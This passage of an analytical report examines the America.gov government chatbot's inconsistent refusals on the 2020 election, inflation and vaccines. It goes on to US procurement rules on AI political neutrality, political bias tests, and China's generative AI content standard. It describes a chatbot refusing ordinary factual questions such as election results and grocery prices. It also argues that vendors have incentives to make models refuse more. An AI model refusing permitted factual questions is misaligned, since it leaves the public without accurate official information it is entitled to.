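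At least one of the chatbot's corrections contained an error. Trump said at the launch that he was the first president to forgo his salary, and the chatbot named George Washington, Herbert Hoover and John F. Kennedy as earlier examples. Washington asked to serve without pay, but he drew the salary Congress set.

The refusals started within hours. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed. Lotz compared notes with colleagues at the news site Axios in several states.

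| Washington time | Subject of the question | What the chatbot did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | 2020 election, third term, climate, grocery prices | Answered, contradicting Trump | ABC News, Legum |
| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking | 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and felony convictions | Refused | ABC News |
| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused | Legum |
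| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answered again | Legum |
| 30 September, about 9.15am | 2020 election, 6 January attack on the Capitol, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused | Lotz |
| 30 September, morning | 2020 election, inflation | Refused | Raw Story, citing Dale |
| 30 September, hour not given | Fraud in the 2020 election | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, hour not given | Inflation | Answered, contradicting Trump | The Straits Times |
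| 30 September, about 4.45pm | 2020 election, 6 January, Obama's birthplace | Answered again | Lotz |

The accounts disagree about when the refusals began. A story from the news agency AFP in The Straits Times dates them to the day after the launch, but the Associated Press saw them before Trump had finished his speech. The earlier time is almost certainly right, because *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) also reports a refusal at 3.22pm on launch day. AFP may have tried the election question again on 30 September, after a period when the chatbot was answering it.

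Dale and AFP also got opposite results on inflation on the same day. They may have asked at different hours, and they seem to have worded the question differently, with Dale asking about what Trump had inherited and AFP asking about the record under Biden.

The press was least careful about why the chatbot's answers changed. Fortune published the Associated Press text, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), under a headline stating that the White House "made the chatbot stop answering". The text reports only that the answers changed. Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, and AFP said it was unclear whether anyone had.

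### Four explanations

Someone may have edited the system prompt or added a filter on questions, since refusals on several subjects appeared together soon after reporters began posting embarrassing answers. The operators could attach a special response to a chosen input. Stan describes a hidden joke in which anyone who typed "play Minecraft" got a rewritten version of the poem that ends the game. Even a small edit to a system prompt can change a chatbot's answers on many subjects. In May 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok's public version caused it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

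The wording of the refusals is weaker evidence. On launch day the chatbot declined "political questions", and the next morning it told Lotz, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." The mention of election results could come from a new rule, or the model could have added it because Lotz had just asked about an election.

A changed instruction does not easily explain why the answers came back on Tuesday evening, disappeared for some users by Wednesday morning and came back again that afternoon. The operators would have had to reverse the change and reintroduce it, or apply it to only some of their servers. Both happen in ordinary software work, particularly in a rushed first week.

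David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, offered Lotz a more innocent explanation. The system prompt may always have told the models to avoid political commentary. A factual question about a disputed election is a borderline case under that rule, so a model might answer it one time and refuse it the next by chance. A reporter in Florida did get different responses to "Who won the 2020 election?" and to a question about what federal sources say about it.

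Chance alone doesn't explain the pattern well, though. Lotz and an editor in New Jersey each asked about the same three subjects, and all six replies were refusals. If the model refused half the time, and each reply was independent, six refusals in a row would occur 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). A model that refused 90% of the time would give six in a row 53% of the time (0.9⁶), but it would almost never have produced the long list of answers from Tuesday morning.

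The replies may not have been independent, however. America.gov tells users that it may store some answers for up to two hours and reuse them without running the model again. A single chance refusal could therefore have gone to everyone who typed the same question until it expired, and would have looked to them like a policy. Users could also have received old answers after the operators had changed the rules. But storage can't fully explain the refusals, because something had to produce the first one, and the gap between Tuesday's refusals and Wednesday's was much longer than two hours.

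The fourth possibility is that Gemini and Grok treat political questions differently. If the software sends some users to one model and some to the other, two colleagues could get opposite responses at the same time, as happened at Axios when a reporter in Arkansas got the 2020 result. This would explain why responses varied between users better than why they varied from hour to hour, unless the operators also changed how they divided questions between the models. The operators have not described how they do this.

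It seems most likely that someone deliberately changed the chatbot on launch day, and that stored answers or an uneven rollout made the change harder to see. The evidence is circumstantial, and it comes from reporters who each asked a few questions and had reason to write up the striking results.

### What the White House said

Officials did not confirm or deny a change. According to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026), an unnamed official told Dale on launch day that the site would "continue to be updated" with new features and the most accurate federal information. The next day the White House gave Axios a nearly identical statement.

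Taken at face value, this describes normal practice. Every operator in the earlier cases changed its chatbot after launch, and the British team tells GOV.UK Chat's checker to block political rhetoric. There is also a reasonable argument for keeping a service that helps with passports and Medicare out of party politics. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, posted a screenshot of the chatbot's 2020 answer on the first day, five weeks before the midterm elections. A cautious official of either party might not want a government website to supply campaign material.

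But accuracy can't justify refusing to give the 2020 result, because the first answer was accurate. The result is also an official record, and the site exists to explain official records. The same official told Dale that the president and administration "have been clear" about the 2020 election, but their position differs from that record. Grocery prices are even further from political commentary, since the government collects and publishes them every month.

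A refusal can be politically slanted even when its wording is neutral. If the chatbot will name the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but not the 2020 election, its refusals favour the candidate who lost in 2020. A tester could check for this with a swap test, changing only the year in the question and comparing refusal rates. Equal rates would support the White House's account, while a large gap for 2020 would be hard to explain innocently.

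### What nobody outside can check

Such a test could show that the chatbot treats 2020 differently, but not who decided that it should or why. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the variation might be due to probability, or that the guardrails might be aligning the answers with what the president's party wants. A model can write the same sentence whether it has learned to be wary of a heated subject or has instructions to avoid it.

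The GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the guardrails. When Axios asked the chatbot, it replied that it could not "share or reconstruct internal instructions". A fuller reply would have been weak evidence of what the guardrails were, since a model can generate a plausible but false set of instructions as easily as a false rule about tips.

Four records would answer most of the open questions about the refusals: the system prompt, the rules in any filter, the method for choosing between the two models, and a dated log of changes to all three. The log matters most because anyone could use it to check whether an edit came minutes before the first refusal. Publishing such material is feasible, since xAI, then Grok's maker, began releasing Grok's system prompts after the May 2025 incident. The British government keeps its prompts private to make misuse harder, but a log could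 give the date and subject of each change without the exact wording.

Because a federal agency runs the site, anyone can request these records under the Freedom of Information Act. The GSA could withhold parts of them as a supplier's trade secrets or internal deliberations, and disputing that could take years.

### Faithful to the source and still wrong

On inflation, the chatbot did what its designers promised. AFP asked whether the United States had its worst inflation ever under Biden, as the president had claimed. The chatbot correctly answered that it had not, citing the consumer price index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Annual inflation under Biden peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, compared with 14.8% in March 1980.

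A chatbot tied to official sources can keep a government honest only while those sources are accurate. The BLS has long compiled its statistics with some independence from politicians, but that independence is limited. Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, is an example of a source that changed its position. For years its website stated that vaccines do not cause autism. In September 2025, Trump repeated the long-disproven claim of a link and said he was going on a hunch, as PBS's *RFK Jr. says the Trump administration is following gold standard science* describes. In November the CDC, under the health secretary and longtime vaccine opponent Robert F. Kennedy Jr., rewrote the page. The agency now calls the old statement "not an evidence-based claim",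 on the grounds that studies have not ruled out a link.

No study can rule out every possible link, so that standard would leave almost any claim of safety unproven. Existing research points firmly against a link between vaccines and autism. A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children, led by Anders Hviid, found no higher risk of autism among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Another Danish study, published in 2025 and covering about 1.2 million children, found no link between autism and the aluminium in early childhood vaccines.

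Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, and the search returns the rewritten page. A reply that repeats the page would be misleading, but it could score a perfect 1.0 for groundedness because the page supports every claim in it. An evaluator who checks accuracy against official pages would pass it too. If the model instead drew on its training and correctly replied that large studies have found no link, a strict guardrail against hallucination would mark that claim as unsupported and might block it.

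| Question | Official source | Position of Trump or his officials | Independent evidence | An answer faithful to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | The BLS price index shows it was not | It was | Agrees with the index | True |
| Who won in 2020? | The certified result names Biden | Trump | Audits and recounts found no significant fraud | True |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | The CDC page calls "they do not" unproven | They may | Large studies find no link | Misleading |

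For the first two questions, the official record differs from the official position, so a user can compare them. On vaccines, the record now states the official position, so a chatbot that searches only the record may find nothing that contradicts it. Other federal pages may still carry the older advice. If they do, the reply depends on which page the search ranks first, and whoever sets the ranking is making a medical judgement, perhaps without knowing it.

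Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News's medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026). She found that it got some right and some wrong. Thirty-seven questions are too few to estimate the chatbot's error rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be roughly 10 to 16 percentage points either way for error rates between 10% and 50%. Health questions do, however, test the site's central promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". That is a promise that answers will be grounded in those sources, but many users will take it to mean that the answers are true.

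Kennedy encouraged that confusion on launch day. According to Gounder, Kennedy said at a health summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and that it might contradict officials who recommend a vaccine. But America.gov's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, so a patient who uses it to check his department's advice doesn't get the independent view that makes a second opinion useful.

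Some of the chatbot's health answers are still right. In August 2026 Trump claimed that the country was requiring 72 "jabs" for children. Legum found that the chatbot rejected this, explaining that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. Much of the CDC's older material remains sound, and the chatbot can draw on it as long as that material stays online.

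A government can therefore change an official chatbot's answers by editing or deleting web pages, without changing the model or its instructions. In mid-2025 the administration took down the website that hosted the national climate assessments. If it also removed the remaining climate-science pages, the chatbot might no longer give the answer about warming that the Associated Press got. The public can trace changes to pages because outside archives keep copies, but it has no way to see changes to America.gov's instructions.

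### How to get an answer corrected

The Information Quality Act, also called the Data Quality Act, looks like the most useful law. Congress passed it in December 2000 as one section of a spending bill. It requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to set standards for the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of information that agencies release. Each agency must also have a procedure for affected people to seek corrections. The person identifies the statement, explains why it falls short and how it affects them, and proposes new wording. Under guidance from 2019, the agency should reply within 120 days. Anyone dissatisfied can appeal, but the appeal goes to the same agency.

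The procedure suits a printed report better than a chatbot. OMB's guidelines, written in 2002, exclude correspondence with individuals, and the GSA could argue that a reply written for one user is a kind of correspondence. The user could answer that the site is open to everyone and stores replies for reuse, which makes it more like a publication. Even if the user won that point, the reply might have changed several times within the 120 days, so the user would need a screenshot showing the date and the exact question. Refusals are even harder to challenge because they contain no false statement to correct.

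If the source page is wrong, the GSA can fairly reply that its chatbot quoted the page correctly. The mother who asked about autism would then have to take her request to the CDC, where the officials responsible for the rewrite would have a say in the reply. They have already used the same law, the Data Quality Act, for the opposite purpose by citing it on the rewritten page as the reason for the change.

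Courts offer little help if the agency refuses to make a correction. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt producers' group and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged federal statements about salt and blood pressure. A federal appeals court ruled that the Act gives no one a legal right to accurate information, and other courts have mostly agreed.

People have had more success challenging deletions in court. In early 2025 federal health agencies took down pages to comply with Trump's order on gender, and the group Doctors for America sued. Judge John Bates ordered the agencies to restore the pages. He found that they had probably broken a different law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to give notice before ending or substantially changing an important information product. Someone might try the same argument if America.gov stopped answering a whole class of questions.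 They would first have to show that it used to answer those questions and that someone decided it should stop, and the best evidence of both is the unpublished instructions.

### Applications from 2027

These gaps will matter more when the site does more than answer questions. Joe Gebbia, the Airbnb co-founder who led its development, said at the launch that it would move "from answers to actions" in 2027. Lotz reports that the next version, due early that year, should let people complete forms, applications and renewals, including enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

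The executive order gives OMB 90 days, until 28 December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect. According to Stan, the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, but leaves out tax filing, the defence department and the intelligence agencies. People will sign in through Login.gov, the existing federal account system, and the order forbids the site to create "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans. These terms deal with access and privacy, but a connected agency will also need to know who is responsible for a wrong reply, how long a stored answer about eligibility can stay in use after a rule changes, and whether it will be told about changes to the instructions.

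Someone whose question the chatbot declines as too political has no decision to appeal, unlike an applicant whom Medicare turns down. A question about whether an immigrant qualifies for a benefit could easily be a borderline case, since immigration is among the subjects on which the chatbot contradicted Trump at launch. The dispute over the 2020 answers did users little harm, because they could look up the result elsewhere in seconds. Users would find it much harder to look up whether a particular family qualifies for a particular programme, and the site was built to answer that kind of question.

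## The US "unbiased AI" rules: writing neutrality into contracts

America.gov runs on models from two private companies. Since December 2025, federal agencies that buy such models have had to write political neutrality into the contract. The requirement stems from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. According to the order, "ideological biases or social agendas" make models less accurate. Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. The order restricts what agencies buy but not private sales.

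Agencies may buy only models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, is harder to interpret.

### What "intentionally encode" covers

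Under the neutrality principle, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their replies in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order does not define "partisan", "ideological" or "dogma".

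The ban on encoding judgments would probably apply to some simple cases as follows.

| What the developer does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Trains a model on text that happens to lean one way | Allowed |
| Secretly instructs the model to favour one party | Forbidden |
| Gives the same instruction and shows it to every user | Probably allowed |
| Gives the same instruction and shows it only to the agency | Unclear |
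| Lets the model write a one-sided speech when a user requests one | Allowed |

The ban in the first row matters most in practice. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) traces political slant partly to training data and human feedback, which are often unintentionally biased. A model could therefore lean heavily towards one party without its developer breaking the ban. A company that discovers the lean in testing and releases the model anyway is a borderline case, because it did not create the slant on purpose but chose to keep it.

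Because the ban depends on intent, deliberately correcting a bias can look more suspicious than the accidental bias itself. A cautious American vendor might hesitate to correct stereotypes about men and women, like the accidental ones that were corrected in the Austrian careers chatbot, because the order lists "unconscious bias" among the DEI concepts it objects to. The vendor would have a good defence, since the order also objects to sex discrimination, but an official would have to accept that defence.

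The exception for "readily accessible" judgments makes part of the principle a disclosure requirement. Trump told OMB, the White House's budget office, to let vendors comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A company could apparently sell a model with a political viewpoint if it disclosed that viewpoint. But the end user of a public chatbot is a citizen asking about, say, a heating grant, and a system prompt in a procurement officer's files is not readily accessible to that person.

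A citizen who receives a slanted answer cannot sue under the order, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

### From the order to a contract

OMB's director set out the details on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) observes that the memo reads more like the usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title.

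An agency must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

These reveal little about political slant. An agency that decides it needs more can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. In a footnote, Vought acknowledged that agencies may need this extra material for public-facing models. Requesting it is optional, so a department could buy a chatbot for citizens without seeing its system prompt.

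The contract must make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment". If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default, and the order then requires the vendor to pay the cost of taking the system out of service. Under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law, a contractor that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a material requirement can owe three times the government's loss.

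Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff who use models a process for reporting violations. They had to include the terms in new contracts immediately and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts no later than the next extension. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

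### How the Department of Energy applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an instruction to its contracting officers dated 8 May, shows how an agency can apply these requirements. The instruction could apply, for example, if the department hired a company to build a chatbot that answers homeowners' questions about energy rebates.

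Before inviting bids, the office that wants the chatbot assesses its likely impact, including on civil rights and privacy, and decides how much bias testing the system needs. A high-impact system also needs legal review and the agreement of the department's chief AI officer. The winning company then signs a contract with a clause headed "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles", which also binds its subcontractors.

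The clause defines neutrality differently from the order. The chatbot must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. Because this test depends on the pattern of answers, a vendor could fail it without intending any slant. Users can still explicitly request a particular perspective, but the clause drops the order's exception for judgments that are readily accessible to them, so a vendor could no longer defend a slanted chatbot by pointing to a published system prompt.

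The company must test for slant and verify its compliance every year. It must also warn the department before making changes likely to affect neutrality. If the department finds a serious breach, it can send a written notice and set a period for the company to fix the problem at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend part of the system, record the failure against the company in future bids, or terminate the contract.

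The clause sets no numerical threshold for "systematically", and it doesn't specify whether neutrality or truth takes priority when they conflict. If a homeowner asks whether burning gas warms the climate, a truthful yes disfavours the viewpoint that it doesn't. An official who read "any viewpoint" literally could object to that answer, even though one who cared most about accuracy would approve it.

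The clause does not apply to the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories. The department said it excluded these contracts because the policy is difficult to apply to research, and it promised further guidance.

### Three versions of one clause

The GSA runs America.gov and buys technology for much of the government, so the wording of its contracts affects many vendors. It published the first draft of a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March 2026 and a second draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two and finds that the June draft was stricter only on neutrality. The final text took effect on 19 October, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy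 for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model put accuracy and objectivity first |
| Ban on ideological slant | Yes, naming diversity, equity and inclusion | Yes, in general terms | Mostly removed |
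| Government's own tests | At any time, by methods it need not disclose | At any time, disclosing the methods only if it penalises the contractor for bias | Still allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing a system after termination | All reasonable costs | Reasonable costs up to a cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the value of the affected order |

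The March draft also dropped both of the order's exceptions. Read literally, it could have put a contractor in breach if its model wrote a partisan speech at a user's request. By June the GSA had given contractors more protection. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a contractor would owe removal costs only if it received written notice and failed to fix the problem.

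The GSA mostly removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments from the final version. But M-26-04 still requires contracts to address both unbiased AI principles, so an agency that buys a chatbot through the GSA may need to add its own neutrality clause, as the Department of Energy did. The final text could also change, because the GSA issued it as a deviation from its normal regulations and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

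The most prominent clash between the government and a vendor in this period came early in 2026, when the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* links the order to a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". The dispute was reportedly not about the political content of the model's answers.

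### Instructions that the agency writes itself

An agency could buy a model that passes every test of neutrality, then add a system prompt telling it never to mention an embarrassing official report. The public would get slanted answers even though the vendor had kept its promises.

The rules probably don't prevent this. The order governs which models agencies buy and how developers build them. M-26-04 covers every purchased model, however the agency later modifies or uses it, which keeps the vendor's obligations in force but doesn't limit the agency's modifications. Vought even listed customisable system instructions among the controls that vendors might offer. He expected agencies that develop their own models to document how they trained and tested them, but writing a prompt for a purchased model probably doesn't count as developing one.

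The GSA's June draft came closer, since it listed system prompts and retrieval sources among the ways that slant can enter a system. But it placed the duty on contractors, as the Department of Energy does. If the department told a contractor to add a slanted instruction, the contractor would have to disobey the department or break a clause that only the department can enforce. The contractor might also be unable to warn the public, because the March draft classed system prompts written for the government as government data, which the contractor could use only to carry out the contract.

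The order can be read more broadly. It declares that models "shall be" neutral tools, and agency heads have to follow the president's orders, so an official who slanted a chatbot would arguably be defying the president. That reading offers little protection when the slant favours the president. Other laws might help in extreme cases, such as the Hatch Act, which forbids most federal employees to use their official authority to influence an election. But if federal staff added the political refusals to America.gov, the unbiased AI rules were probably not an obstacle.

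### Testing a model with opposite requests

Both OMB and the Department of Energy mention prompt-pair tests, which work like the sex-swap tests but change only the political side of a request. For example, a tester might write "Write the case for subsidising heat pumps" and "Write the case against subsidising heat pumps". A judge, usually another model, compares the two replies for depth, tone, evidence and willingness to help.

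Anthropic released such a test in November 2025. It had 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from formal writing to humour, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. Anthropic reported the share of pairs in which the model treated both sides alike, the share of replies that acknowledged opposing views, and the share of requests it refused.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Replies acknowledging opposing views | Refusals |
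|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a test that scores each reply separately instead of comparing replies directly. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge model scored the replies for five faults: stating a political opinion as its own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's view, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that its models were least neutral when responding to strongly worded liberal prompts.

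OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed any political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

Both companies had an interest in the results, and each used its own model as the judge. Anthropic repeated its grading with GPT-5, whose grades matched Claude's about nine times in ten. Newer versions have since replaced all the models in the table, so an agency can use the methods but would need new scores.

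Two reasonable judges can still disagree about the same pair of replies. Suppose a chatbot gives four reasons for subsidising heat pumps in one reply and four reasons against in another, and ends only the second with a caveat that heat pumps usually cut emissions. A judge who counts reasons would pass the pair. A judge who counts caveats would fail it for favouring subsidies, because only the case against them has one. Neither test considers whether the caveat is true. The company could satisfy both judges by deleting it, but if it is true, users would then know less.

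Anthropic's figures show the same problem across whole models. Llama 4 did far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handed pairs but slightly better at acknowledging opposing views. A department could therefore change which model scored higher by changing the measure in the contract.

An overall score also doesn't show which side the failures favour. A model that scores 94% on 1,350 pairs fails 81 of them. If 41 failures favour the left and 40 the right, the model is unreliable but has no consistent slant. If 75 favour one side, the model would probably breach the Department of Energy's ban on systematically favouring a viewpoint. Any contract with a threshold therefore needs to limit the difference between the number of failures favouring each side, as well as the total.

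### Letting people judge

Another way to measure slant is to have the public rate the answers. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans the replies of 24 models to 30 political questions and collected about 180,000 ratings. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Respondents rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. They saw less slant when the researchers prompted the models to be neutral.

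The agreement between Republicans and Democrats is good evidence that the raters were not just objecting to answers they disliked. But a true statement can still seem slanted. Many people might think "Joe Biden won the 2020 election" favours one side, and a vendor paid according to public ratings would have a reason to soften it. Ratings are most useful for questions of values, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. For questions of fact, whoever judges an answer needs to check the evidence first.

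### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, both in theory and in practice. Their theoretical argument begins with the political spectrum, which has no neutral point because the moderate views between left and right are a political position too. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because inaction tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours particular values, such as tolerance and civility.

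They add that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral. Judging neutrality by its effects would require knowing how each answer changed what people believed and did, and judging it by intent would require knowing what the developers were really thinking. There are also technical obstacles. People choose the training data and rate the model's answers, and their choices carry their biases. Because replies vary by chance, a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

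*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. Rawls thought neutral effects were impossible to achieve. The executive order's ban on "intentionally" encoding judgments demands only neutral aims, so the argument that complete neutrality is impossible does not defeat it. But testing a chatbot's answers can't establish intent. The Department of Energy's ban on systematically favouring "any viewpoint" is easier to test, but no truthful chatbot could comply if that includes false viewpoints.

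Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four concern single answers:

| Approach | What the model does with a question about heat pump subsidies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
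| Avoidance | Explains how a heat pump works | The user's actual question remains open |
| Reasonable pluralism | Sets out the main views on subsidies | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and the answer gets long |
| Output transparency | Gives a view and labels it as slanted | The user still receives a slanted answer |

Three more apply to a whole system. In the approach they call uniform neutrality, the system gives similar answers whatever it knows about the user. For a question x and two sets of details about users, K and L, they write this as

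M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the system's set of answers. A tester could check this by asking the same question as a Democrat and as a Republican. But a chatbot that praised the government to everyone would pass, so consistency is not enough.

The eighth approach uses many models with different leanings so that none dominates. It suits a market better than an official service, which has no rivals.

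*Embracing Contradiction* also reports a trial in which Fisher and colleagues tested nine models on 7,314 political queries. Refusals scored perfectly for safety but poorly for usefulness. A contractor penalized for slanted answers but not for refusals would have an obvious incentive to make its model refuse. The Department of Energy's clause limits only slanted answers, so an agency would need to add a limit on refusals.

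### Hidden slant and pressure on vendors

Supporters of the rules have their strongest case when a chatbot's slant is hidden. Newspaper readers usually know their paper's politics, but users of an official chatbot expect impartial information and can't see the system prompt. Spending taxes on a service that quietly promoted one party would be hard to justify. A government is also entitled to specify what it buys, just as it sets safety requirements for its vehicles. The order allows for technical limits, lets vendors choose their methods and does not require them to hand over a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

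Industry critics object mainly to the vagueness of the terms and to who bears the risk. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported on more than 75 comments about the June draft. Palantir, which sells software that can run other companies' models, formally urged the GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of a model it did not make. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, wrote that contractors in that position cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality".

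These companies have money at stake, but vague terms would cause trouble even for a vendor that wanted to comply. Since nobody has defined "ideological dogma", the vendor has to guess which answers an official will dislike. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to examine how their systems handle politically and socially sensitive questions. A cautious company might respond by making its model vaguer about the 2020 election or vaccines, even if nobody in government had asked it to. If it sold the same model to the public, private users would get the vaguer answers too.

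The GSA's final clause addresses part of this criticism. It sets a "reasonable efforts" standard, which a contractor can meet, and caps what a dispute could cost the contractor. The comments evidently had some effect, since the GSA tightened its neutrality terms in June and removed most of them after the summer's objections. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some commenters on the drafts welcomed the result but still worried about how it would work in practice.

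One worry is that the government can still test for "other factors determined by the Government" and suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The clause stays in force until the GSA rescinds or replaces it, so a later administration with different politics could use the same words to test for different ideas.

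## China's content standard: state values turned into test questions

Unlike the American rules restricting ideological slant, China's rules set a score that a model must reach. They apply to every company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, so they cover general chatbots such as DeepSeek as well as those on government websites.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require these services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". That is the Communist Party's name for twelve ideals, including democracy, freedom, equality, patriotism and friendship. An engineer can't judge from the ideals alone whether a particular answer is acceptable. The measures are a little more specific about what they prohibit, such as inciting subversion, harming the nation's image and undermining national unity.

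A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. If a company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, regulators can suspend its service. The measures don't apply to AI that a company or university develops but never offers to the public.

### From the measures to a standard

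In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, SAC/TC260, set out what the assessment should contain. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003, turned the prohibitions into lists and percentages. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard with most of the same numbers, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its code, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not legally binding in itself. Companies follow it to show that they meet the 2023 measures, which are binding.

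Regulators still apply those measures. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing process, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which run on models someone else had already filed, had registered separately with local offices.

The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, also tell government departments to comply with the 2023 measures and to use only filed models for answering questions. A Chinese city that wanted its own version of MyCity would therefore start with a model whose maker had already completed the political tests.

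### Thirty-one risks and three question banks

The national standard lists 31 risks in five groups. For each risk, it recommends a minimum number of test questions and, in the first two groups, a minimum number of keywords.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image | 200 | 50 |
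| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex or age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | – | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | – | 20 |
| Failures in services with special safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | – | 20 |

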